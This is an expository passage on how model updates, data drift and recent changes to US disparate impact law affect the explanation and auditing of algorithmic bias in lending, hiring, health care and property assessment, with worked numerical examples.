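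Copies of one system can also come to differ. If two branches of the bank retrain their copies on their own customers, the same application could succeed at one branch and fail at the other on the same day. *Regulating AI Adaptation* found that models that detect collapsed lungs often did worse at hospitals where they had not been trained. Retraining on a new hospital's data largely fixed this but made results at the original hospital significantly worse, so the newest version is not always the best one for a given person. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis et al., 2026) found that repeated retraining on clinical data changed predictions more for some social groups than for others.

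### Update opacity

Update opacity is the inability to say why a new version of a model gives a different output on the same input. Hatherley argues that ordinary post-hoc explanations cannot remove it because they describe one version at a time, so they can show how the system reasons now but not how its reasoning has changed.

Suppose that last year the bank approved anyone who earned at least £28,000. An update then added the rule that people who earn less than £45,000 must also live in a favoured postcode. The applicant with £30,000 and another postcode would have got a loan last year but doesn't get one now. Using the same town as before, SHAP divides her two results like this:

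| Percentage points | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval rate | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Her income | +20 | −25 | −45 |
| Her postcode | 0 | −35 | −35 |
| Her result | 100 | 0 | −100 |

Comparing the two columns shows that postcode used to be irrelevant, which the new version's column can't show alone. An analyst could learn more by running both versions on many applications. The versions would disagree only about people who earn between £28,000 and £45,000 and live outside the favoured postcodes, which is exactly the group the update affected. Hatherley's argument is therefore right about explaining the new version alone, but the same methods can help explain an update if somebody has kept the old version. These methods still wouldn't show what in the new training data led to the postcode rule.

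Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard, since doctors also change their minds, often without telling colleagues why, and medical guidelines change for reasons many doctors never learn. He replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the advice on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful. But he thinks machine learning systems deserve more concern because a small update can change their outputs drastically, one system can influence millions of decisions, and people tend to defer to automated advice. A human expert can also answer questions about why her advice has changed.

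That last point is weaker for language models, because they can also answer such questions. However, their answers may be no more faithful than the chains of thought that left out religion, and a new version has no access to the old one's calculations.

### Explaining the change or limiting it

One of Hatherley's remedies is the bi-factual explanation, an account of why two versions of a model treated similar cases differently. The applicant might be told: "Last year's version approved people with your income anywhere, but this year's approves them only in some postcodes." Hatherley notes that researchers have done little to develop such explanations, and expects them to be approximations, like other post-hoc explanations. They would also give busy people more to read.

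He also suggests update cards, short notices for users on how a new version's accuracy, training data and known biases differ from the old one's. These are impractical if the model changes every other day. They also describe the model in general, so a card might show that approvals fell in some areas without explaining any particular refusal.

Developers could instead try to prevent surprising changes. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and others found that people who had learned when to trust a system performed worse after an update that broke those expectations. They proposed a compatibility score:

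C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

The lender with 1,000 applicants in each group got 800 decisions right in each, or 1,600 in total. Suppose that an updated version gets 1,520 of these right again, so C is 0.95. It also corrects 120 old mistakes, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. That looks like a good update. But suppose that all 80 new mistakes are refusals of good borrowers in group B, and all 120 corrections are in group A, half of them good borrowers and half bad:

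| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved, old version | 80% | 80% |
| Good borrowers approved, new version | 90% | 60% |
| Bad borrowers approved, old version | 20% | 20% |
| Bad borrowers approved, new version | 5% | 20% |
| Compatibility score | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The new version no longer has equal error rates, and the selection-rate gap has grown from 12 to 20 points. Calculating the score for each group would have given a warning, though 0.90 still looks reassuring for a group in which a quarter of the good borrowers who used to get loans no longer do.

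Hatherley points out that high compatibility tends to limit how much an update can improve a model. Calculating the compatibility score also requires knowing the right answers, which a lender doesn't have for people it refused.

### A compatible update that dropped patients

*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in records of 78,475 emergency department visits. The researchers trained a model to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then updated it by adding laboratory results. About 17% of patients had no results after three hours. For comparison, they also retrained the model without the new data.

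They used a version of the compatibility score for rankings: of the pairs of patients that the old model put in the right order, how many does the new one also put in the right order? The answer was 94% to 95%, whether both patients in the pair had laboratory results, neither did, or only one. Yet when the researchers used each model to list the 20% of visits with the highest risk, the results for untested patients were very different:

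| Share of admitted patients on the list | Retrained on old data | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Untested patients | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| All patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |

The updated model found more of the admitted patients overall, but nearly stopped finding those who had not had tests. This happened in every race, age, sex and insurance group, and again at a second hospital. There, the share of untested patients found had its largest relative fall among Black patients, from 14.9% to 1.6%. They were also the group least likely to have had tests.

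Siddappa and colleagues traced most of the loss to the model learning that untested patients are usually at lower risk. This is true on average, and the updated model estimated these patients' risk more accurately than the old one. In another variant, they left the old model unchanged except for an added term for laboratory data. An explanation of an untested patient's score would then cite the same factors as before, but the list still included only 7.3% of these patients because tested patients had overtaken them. An analyst may therefore have to look at other people's scores to explain why someone dropped off a list.

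Reserving a share of the list for untested patients brought their rate back to 18.7% and barely lowered the overall figure, but it didn't help every group equally. At the first hospital, the rate for untested Black patients recovered to 11.7%, still below the 14.2% achieved by retraining on the old data.

### How people respond to changed explanations

*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested in online experiments whether users notice when a model starts giving different reasons and become more careful. Each participant judged 30 cases with advice from a model, which highlighted the two features that mattered most to each prediction. Halfway through, the researchers announced an update. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half, but some people saw the same kind of explanation as before, while others saw different features highlighted.

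In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few of them knew much about. In two others, 806 people judged whether borrowers would default. People could tell that the explanations had changed, especially if they had understood the first version well. But Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that this affected how often people followed the model's advice.

People's reported trust did change in the loan experiments. It rose when the explanations switched from features that seemed irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as income, and fell when they switched the other way. In both the mushroom and the loan experiments, people who perceived a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the model had become more accurate, although they had received no feedback on its accuracy.

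The explanations were much simpler than real ones, and the participants were not loan officers. Still, the results suggest that a bank can't rely on its staff to act when an updated model starts using a dubious feature. Staff may notice the feature and trust the model less, but follow its advice anyway.

### Deciding which updates to disclose

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that the owner of a high-risk system should tell users about updates that matter to them, but not about every update, because too many notices would hide the important ones. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but many smaller updates also change the advice that users get. For these, they propose a rule. The owner measures several properties of the system when it is first deployed, such as its accuracy and its stability across groups, and measures them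 again after each update. It discloses the update if:

Δ(measurements at deployment, measurements now) > ε

Δ is a measure of distance, such as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is a threshold chosen for that system.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to decide where to treat stroke patients. An update slightly improves the model's overall performance but makes it recommend transferring some elderly patients more often. The rule would trigger a short notice on the doctor's screen saying that advice for patients over 75 may differ from before, with optional details.

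The rule covers only changes in the quantities a lender measures. In the example above, a lender that measured only accuracy would see a change of two points and might disclose nothing, even though the approval rate for good borrowers in group B fell by 20 points. The rule also compares each version with the one first deployed, so an update that restored the original behaviour would trigger no notice, even though it might surprise people who had got used to the versions in between.

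### Does an audit survive an update?

An audit of a model may no longer be true after the model is updated. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which updates would leave the selection-rate gap unchanged. An earlier proposal allowed only updates that kept the model's answers on the auditor's test cases, which in practice ruled out almost any real change. Ajarra and Basu instead have the model's owner say what kind of model they may switch to. The auditor then looks for one model of that kind with the same gap, or for all of them. Both tasks are possible with enough data if the list of candidate models is finite, but finding all of them can be impossible for very flexible kinds of model.

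Even when such a guarantee holds, it covers only the gap. If a lender switched from a model that relies on income to one that relies on postcode and has the same gap, the audit result would still be correct, but the explanation would be out of date.

Auditors can also run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases and compare their gaps. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show that this is less simple than it sounds. They measure the change as:

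change = average over all periods of (|gap of updated model| − |gap of original model|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not which group it favours. Suppose the original model has no gap and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. In a sample of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, chance will make the original model appear to have a gap of about 2 points on average. The audit subtracts this apparent gap and estimates the increase at about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over more periods makes the auditor more confident in the estimate but doesn't remove the error.

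The method for calculating the margin of error also affects the verdict. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one common method to another raised correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and wrong ones from 3 to 43, although the data and the width of the margins stayed the same. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were that the gap had shrunk by more than half a point when it had not.

Even a real reduction in bias may not be an improvement. In Ceross and Zhu's analysis of census data on employment, updating the model narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted the records to represent the population, the gap widened by 0.53 points. Ceross and Zhu ask auditors to state which versions, periods and populations they compared, how they got their data, how they calculated the uncertainty,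 what size of change they had decided in advance to count, and each group's results under both versions.

### What an outsider can still check

All of these comparisons require the old version. An auditor can keep a copy of an open model, but a company that hosts a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. An auditor who saved the prompts and answers can still recalculate approval rates and count how often the reasoning mentioned religion, but can't change the postcode in a refused application and run it again. Testing the replacement can't establish why the old model refused the application, because the replacement may have a different bias or, as the work on GPT-2 and Llama showed, the same bias in different internal components.

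Keeping the model's parameters doesn't guarantee identical results either. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same models on the same records and changed only how computers stored the numbers and did the arithmetic. In one test, a language model predicted who was employed, and the audit allowed the selection rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points. With precise arithmetic, the model selected 45% of people and failed with a gap of 5.7 points. In a faster, less precise format that many companies use, it selected 54% and passed with a gap of 4.2 points. When Zhang and Chu made the model select as many people in the faster format as it had with precise arithmetic, it failed again, so the faster format hadn't made it fairer.

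Most verdicts stayed the same, and those that changed between pass and fail were already too close to call. Individual decisions are a greater concern. When a smaller model used slightly less precise arithmetic, decisions changed for about 40 people near the threshold on each of two graphics processors, but only a little over half of them were the same people. For the rest, getting a loan could depend on which processor handled their application.

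Language models that vary their wording from run to run add more noise. In a small test of medical systems built on language models, *Instability Floors* (2026) reports that repeating an identical case changed 5 of 24 results. Four of the five changes to the patient's demographic description altered fewer results. An auditor who wants to compare a hosted model in March with its successor in September should therefore run each case several times on the March version while it is still available. Otherwise, the auditor won't know whether a different answer in September came from the update or would have appeared on a second run in March.

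## Can a system become biased without being changed?

A disparity can grow even if nobody touches the model. Take the lender that approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups, and suppose a factory closes in the area where most of group B live. The share of B who would repay drops from 40% to 30%. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give a formula for the effect on approvals:

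approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the share of a group who would repay, and TPR and FPR are the approval rates for good and bad borrowers. B's approval rate falls from 44% to 38%, so the gap in approval rates between the groups grows from 12 to 18 percentage points. The share of approved borrowers in B who repay falls from 73% to 63%. The lender is now more biased by demographic parity and predictive parity, but its error rates are still equal across groups.

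This assumes that good borrowers' applications in each group look the same as before, and that bad borrowers' applications do too. If the closure also cut the incomes of people who would still repay, the model might refuse more of them, which would change the error rates too. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a model with any ability to tell good borrowers from bad can't keep demographic parity when repayment rates change, unless the changes cancel out. For this lender, that would require both groups' repayment rates to move by the same number of percentage points.

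*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) popularised the term "fairness drift" for a change in the disparity between groups after a system is deployed. An earlier paper, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, had already used the term for performance that drifts differently in different groups. Davis and colleagues trained models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter until 2023, on nearly 1.6 million later operations.

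The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but lost more for Black patients. The gap in accuracy between women and men also widened in all three models. By another measure, however, the pneumonia model's gap between the sexes narrowed over time. Its risk estimates got worse for men and stayed about as good for women, which shows that a gap can narrow without anyone being better off. Updates designed to restore overall performance narrowed some gaps, widened others and left the rest unchanged.

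### A property tax in a moving market

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor estimates what each home is worth, and the owner's tax bill is proportional to that estimate. For years the county overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a higher effective tax rate. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied what happened when the assessor began using a machine learning model. The study's main fairness standard is that the county should value every home at the same share of its sale price, so it compares homes by price rather than by a protected attribute of their owners.

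The old method fitted a linear formula to each township, so an extra bedroom or square foot added the same value everywhere in it. This averaged over cheap and expensive areas, so the method overvalued low-priced homes and undervalued high-priced ones. Staff also adjusted individual values by hand without documenting why. The new model combines many small decision trees, so the value it assigns to a bedroom can depend on the rest of the house and its location. It also uses more data, such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport.

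The county reassesses a third of its territory each year and then leaves the values in place until that area's next turn. The new model therefore reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern and western suburbs ("the South") in 2023. To measure the bias, Liu estimated this slope for homes in the same township:

log(assessed value / sale price) = constant + slope × log(sale price)

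A slope of zero means the county values cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their price. Chicago's slope was −0.43 in 2020, so if the county valued a $200,000 home at its full price, it would value a $400,000 home at about $297,000.

Chicago's slope might have changed in 2021 even without the new model, for example because of the pandemic. Liu therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in places that had not yet received the model:

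effect = change in Chicago's slope − change in the suburbs' slope over the same period

This gives the effect of the reform if the slopes would otherwise have moved in parallel. They showed no clear difference in trend before 2021.

Over the next two years, the reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.216, which removed about half of the bias. If the whole adjustment went to the cheaper home, the owner of a $200,000 home would save about $660 a year relative to the owner of a $543,000 home. The average error in Chicago's assessments fell from 40% to 28%. In the northern suburbs, the average error was already lower, at 17%, and the slope did not change significantly. In the South, the slope did not change detectably, with estimated effects ranging from −0.03 to 0.01.

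The Chicago result is less certain than a sample of 176,567 sales suggests, because the model was introduced one region at a time and there are only three regions. Liu's preferred test, which accounts for this, gives a p-value (the chance of a result at least this large if the reform had no effect) of 0.03, or 0.08 when the analysis ignores neighbourhoods' racial composition. A less cautious test that relies on differences between townships gives a p-value below 0.01. The evidence that the effects in Chicago and the South differ is weaker, with a p-value of 0.11 on the preferred test.

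The results for race are even weaker. Before the reform, homes in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments than equally priced homes elsewhere, probably because the old method pulled assessments towards a low local average. The reform seems to have reduced this difference, but the p-value is 0.12.

As part of the reform, the assessor's office introduced a new model and, in 2021 only, also adjusted whole bands of predicted values towards recent sale prices. This adjustment would flatten the slope by design. Chicago's 2024 reassessment omitted it, and the slope still flattened about seven tenths as much, so the adjustment can't explain most of the flattening. Two earlier reassessments by the same administration, without the new model, had changed the slope by at most 0.05.

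### Why the same model erred in opposite directions

In 2017 the South's slope was −0.46, about as steep as Chicago's. It then moved to −0.38 while the county's 2017 values were still in force. Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000, or 120% and 90% of their prices. If the cheap home's price rises to $150,000 and the expensive one's to $440,000, the same assessments are now 80% and 82% of the prices, and the bias has almost disappeared.

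Something similar happened in the South, where prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Liu separated the bias between neighbourhoods from the bias among homes in the same neighbourhood. The slope between neighbourhoods went from −0.23 in 2017 to +0.05 in 2022, mostly because of these price changes. A reassessment in 2020 contributed only 0.03 of the shift. This left little bias between neighbourhoods for the new model to remove. Its values had a slope of −0.08, which would have been an improvement on −0.23 but was slightly worse than the existing +0.05.

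The market also affected the model's errors. The model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached. In Chicago, prices kept rising after the 2021 valuation in the cheap neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new assessments there were soon too low, which helped to reduce the bias against cheap homes. In the South, like-for-like prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had risen by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but rose by only 4% in 2023. The new assessments there were highest relative to sale prices in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest.

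Someone who studied only Chicago in 2021 might conclude that the model makes taxes much fairer, while someone who studied only the South in 2023 might conclude that it makes no difference. Inspecting the model would not settle the matter, because it followed recent prices in both places. Comparing all three regions still does not explain why the 2023 reassessment did not make the South's values more accurate. Liu built substitute models from archived data and found that a flexible model performed slightly worse than a simple regression when the price trend broke. This suggests an explanation, but the county did not use these models.

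### A hiring gap that nobody can explain

Sale prices and a staggered rollout let Liu separate the model from the market, but most auditors have neither. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Staff choose search terms for each vacancy, run them through a commercial platform, TalentClue, and shortlist candidates from the results.

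The gap between the shares of men and women who reached a shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall share shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%, which could explain some of the narrowing. Suppose there were equal numbers of men and women, and 21.25% of the men and 14.75% of the women were shortlisted in 2017. Halving both rates would halve the gap to about 3.3 points without changing women's chances relative to men's.

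Women's relative chances must have improved for the gap to get from there to 1.3 points, but the totals don't show why. Each vacancy may have drawn more applicants, or different ones. The mix of jobs may also have shifted towards part-time vacancies. Over the whole period, women were much less likely than men to be shortlisted for full-time jobs but not for part-time ones, so such a shift could narrow the gap even if staff and software treated every candidate as before. Staff may also have changed how they searched. The records contain no qualifications, experience or search terms, and 24% of them lack the candidate's gender, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate these possibilities.

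The audit found no documented retraining, but TalentClue's matching rules are secret, so the software may still have changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) warns of the same problem with hosted language models, because a provider can change the model behind a name without any sign in the responses.

### Dividing a change among its causes

An analyst with better records can estimate how much of a change came from the people and how much from the model. Suppose the lender's selection-rate gap was 12 points last year and is 20 this year, after an update. If the old model would have produced a gap of 18 with this year's applicants, counting the change in applicants first attributes 6 of the 8 extra points to the applicants and 2 to the update. But if the new model would have produced a gap of 16 with last year's applicants, counting the update first attributes 4 points to each. The Shapley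 value averages the results from the two orders, giving 5 points to the applicants and 3 to the update.

*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and calculates how much each change in the make-up of the applicant population contributed to a change in the model's average output. For example, fewer applicants may have jobs, or more of those with jobs may earn under $50,000. The method takes these categories from a decision tree and reports how much of the change in output they leave unexplained. It doesn't require knowing which applicants would have repaid.

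Error rates do depend on who would have repaid, so they can also change because of the link between features and outcomes. After a rise in interest rates, for instance, people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers may default more often. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in a model's error into three parts:

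- **Harder familiar cases:** kinds of people whom the model already found hard to predict have become more common.
- **A changed link:** the model makes more errors on the same kinds of people.
- **Unfamiliar cases:** the model does badly on kinds of people who were rare or absent before.

The method measures the changed link only on kinds of people who appear in both periods, because the others can't be compared. A missing feature can also show up as a changed link. Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, without using their education. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed link. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

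*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) goes further and estimates which features matter within each part, with margins of error. Its method is related to the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition but compares two settings instead of two groups. It doesn't need a causal graph, but the analyst must decide which features count as background and accept an assumed form for each partial change. The results can point to different remedies. If a diagnosis has become more common because a hospital treats different patients, retraining may help, but if doctors have only started recording it differently, fixing the records may work better.

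Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use the Shapley value to divide a change in a model's performance among the steps of a causal graph. They assume that the graph is correct, that the analyst has data on every variable in it, that the steps can change independently, and that the later data contain no new kinds of cases. The graph matters because, in a simple example they give, the model's error rises by exactly the same amount whether the change is in a feature that influences the outcome or in an outcome that influences the feature. As with income and postcode, the data alone may not show which explanation is right.

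Most of these methods explain a change in overall performance. An analyst could explain a change in the gap between two groups' error rates by applying one of these methods to each group and subtracting the results, if each group has enough cases with known outcomes.

### What explanations of the model miss

Many companies instead monitor a model's outputs and explain them with its input features. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2021) describes a system that compares two groups' scores over time, such as the top tenth of each group, and calculates how much each feature contributes to any gap. The system doesn't need data on actual outcomes, and it can reuse explanations already calculated for individual predictions.

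Such a system might attribute a growing gap to income whether members of B had lost their jobs or a fault had wiped their incomes from the records. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) distinguishes a failed data-processing job, which changes how a feature is produced, from a change in the population.

Feature explanations can also fail to show the drift. In an experiment in *FMMO* (2026), researchers altered the ages and races in a model's input data. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the false positive rate rose by about 33% for the protected group and 26% for the other group. Age was not among the five most important features in the SHAP explanations before or after the change. An auditor who checked only whether the explanations had changed would have passed the model.

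## What does the law require an explanation to show, and how has that changed?

The legal status of an output can change even if the model and the people it assesses stay the same. Suppose an American bank used the rule from the earlier example, lending to people with middling incomes only if they live in a favoured postcode. Until 20 July 2026, the bank risked breaking federal credit regulations if few Black residents lived in those postcodes and it could not justify the rule. Since 21 July, the regulations have prohibited such a rule only if the bank meant to favour or disadvantage people of a particular race. Evidence that postcodes caused the racial gap in lending would once have been much of what a case needed, but now someone also has to show why the bank uses postcodes.

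### Treatment and impact

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but harms one group more than others without adequate justification.

The Supreme Court established the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of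 1964 that covers employment, applies to the consequences of a practice as well as its motive.

Paired applications are natural evidence of disparate treatment. If a hiring model rejects many more applications when only the stated race changes, it is treating people differently because of race. Title VII protects majority groups too, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). A white man could therefore use this test against an employer whose language model favours women and Black candidates, as many aligned models do.

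Title VII also covers decisions with two causes that were each enough to produce the outcome. Since 1991, a worker has been able to win by showing that race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway doesn't have to pay damages or hire the person, but it has still broken the law.

Intent is harder to prove when nobody chose the model's behaviour. An employer who tells a model to penalise Black applicants plainly intends to discriminate, but one who rents a language model may not know that a sentence about religion affects its output, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal this either. A disparate impact claim avoids the problem because it doesn't require intent.

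### What the three steps need from a model

In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact harder to prove, and Congress partly reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the executive branch, sets out the resulting test for employment:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
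2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. The model uses a skills test and the applicant's postcode, which is included because people who live nearby tend to stay in the job longer. It selects 400 of 1,000 white applicants and 280 of 1,000 Black applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points.

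For the first step, the worker needs to connect the gap to a practice. If the practice is the use of postcodes, an expert could retrain the model without them and have it select the same number of people. Suppose the retrained model selects 360 white and 320 Black applicants. The gap falls from 12 points to 4, so postcodes account for 8 points. Neither the 12-point gap alone nor a list of feature weights for one rejected applicant could establish this.

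The worker might instead challenge the whole model. The 1991 Act lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if the worker shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. A neural network whose features interact seems a good candidate, although the employer could reply that its expert can separate them by removing features and retraining the model. If the court accepted the whole model as the practice, the worker would mainly need to compare the people who applied with the people the model selected.

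The second step requires evidence about the job as well as the model. The employer might compare the model's scores with how long people stayed or how well they worked. As with loans, the employer knows these outcomes only for the people it hired. An accurate account of how the model combines postcodes and test scores would not show that either predicts job performance.

For the third step, somebody has to build or find another model. Earlier results give workers some reason for hope, because a learning algorithm may be able to do without a proxy when another feature carries similar information. In this example, the employer could drop postcodes and ask applicants about their travel plans. Suppose 80% of the people hired with the original model stay for a year, and 79% of those hired with the alternative do. With 500 people hired under each model, chance alone could produce a difference of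 about 5 points. The data can't establish which model is better, so the result may depend on who has to prove what.

### Federal agencies abandon the effects test

*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, the law should guarantee equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes, and fear of lawsuits pushes companies to balance their numbers by race.

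The executive order can't repeal a statute, but it told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, to reassess their pending cases and existing court settlements, and to start changing their regulations. It also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same kind of liability. The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order*, a response from a coalition of civil rights groups, argues that the order rests on a misunderstanding of the law and objects that it pushes agencies to ask courts to lift remedies won in earlier cases.

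On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The old regulations barred the department's grant recipients from using methods that had a discriminatory effect, so a police force with a grant might have had to justify the effects of a risk score like COMPAS. The new regulations cover only intentional discrimination. The government was already responsible for enforcing the old ban on discriminatory effects, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue under it.

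The change for lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, Regulation B had said that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaced this with a statement that the Act does not provide for such a test.

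The Act forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes, and the dispute is largely about what "on the basis of" means. The CFPB reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination, because the Supreme Court has looked for wording about the effects of an action before allowing disparate impact claims under other laws. Opponents reply that *Griggs* itself used "on the basis of" when it described discriminatory effects. They add that the Act tells courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. They also point out that the Court allowed disparate impact claims about housing loans under a provision that has no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that a closely connected provision of the housing law had such wording, while the credit law has none.

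A 1976 Senate report says courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and names *Griggs* as a guide. The report is good evidence of what some legislators intended, but the CFPB gives more weight to the text Congress enacted.

Under its new official interpretation, Regulation B still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected attributes if the lender "designed or applied" them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by those attributes. The National Consumer Law Center reproduces the interpretation in its critical analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

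Requiring proof of intent suits a case in which a manager chose postcodes to keep Black customers out. Emails and records of how the bank chose its features would then be better evidence than the shares SHAP assigns to them. The requirement fits badly when a learning algorithm picked the postcodes because they predicted repayment. Nobody may have had an intention about race, and finding out later what the model does may not amount to intent. The Supreme Court has long distinguished between choosing a policy because of its effect on a group and choosing it in spite of that effect.

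Many commenters on the proposed rule warned about this. They told the CFPB that intent is hard to prove and that disparate impact is especially important for automated credit models. Supporters of the rule said that the effects test discouraged innovation and led lenders to think about race when designing policies. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

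### What the government now wants an explanation to prove

The Office of Legal Counsel applied similar reasoning to employment in its opinion of 9 June 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked whether its approach to disparate impact was constitutional, and the Office concluded that it was not.

The Office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race except in very narrow circumstances, and it may not pressure private companies to do so on its behalf. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer's safest course is to adjust its decisions until the results look equal. The Office therefore treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, which a statistical gap can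 help to reveal, and not as a violation in itself.

It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as an example of the pressure. New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The department feared a disparate impact claim if it kept the results, but throwing them out would mean acting on race. It threw them out, and the Supreme Court held this unlawful because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

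To reconcile Title VII with the Constitution, the Office changes what each side has to prove:

| Question | The government's view since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cause | The worker must show that the specific practice caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices |
| Justification | The employer needs only a rational link to a valid business purpose, and its practices are presumed to be job-related |
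| Alternative | The worker must prove that another practice would have less impact and serve the employer just as well, including on cost |

For disparate impact to have any role, "caused" has to mean that the gap would have been smaller without the practice. In the interview example, removing postcodes reduces the gap by 8 points, so the use of postcodes caused those 8 points. The employer could say that the real cause is housing segregation, which it did not create. But that argument would also excuse Duke Power, which did not create the difference in schooling between Black and white men but turned it into a gap in jobs through its requirement.

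A decomposition that assigns the whole gap to "characteristics" would not settle the legal question. It could show that the model treats people with the same characteristics alike, but a practice with a disparate impact does that by definition. A better explanation would compare the gap with and without the practice and state what the employer would have used instead.

The opinion makes the third step especially demanding. Under it, reasonable debate about an alternative's cost or effectiveness isn't enough to override the employer's judgement. The employer whose two models kept 80% and 79% of staff would probably win, because the data leave room for debate. A worker might need a much larger trial of the alternative, which only the employer could run.

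Fixing a model also carries legal risk for an employer, because the Office says that even a neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Dropping postcodes would be safe if the reason were that another model predicts better, but might not be if the reason were to help Black applicants. Yet under the third step of the test, refusing an alternative with less impact counts against the employer.

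This argument has good replies. *Ricci* shows that the law already limited race-based reactions to statistics, which weakens the claim that employers had to react that way. The Office answers that the fire department felt the pressure even though it faced no real liability. The full test also lets an employer keep a requirement it can justify, however unequal the results. The pressure seems greatest where an agency uses a fixed ratio such as the four-fifths rule as a warning sign, because a company can satisfy a ratio by adjusting its numbers.

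Opponents of the CFPB's credit rule said that the agency had given no example of a lender that considered race in order to avoid liability. They also argued that loans, unlike jobs or college places, are not limited to a fixed number, so approving one person need not mean refusing another.

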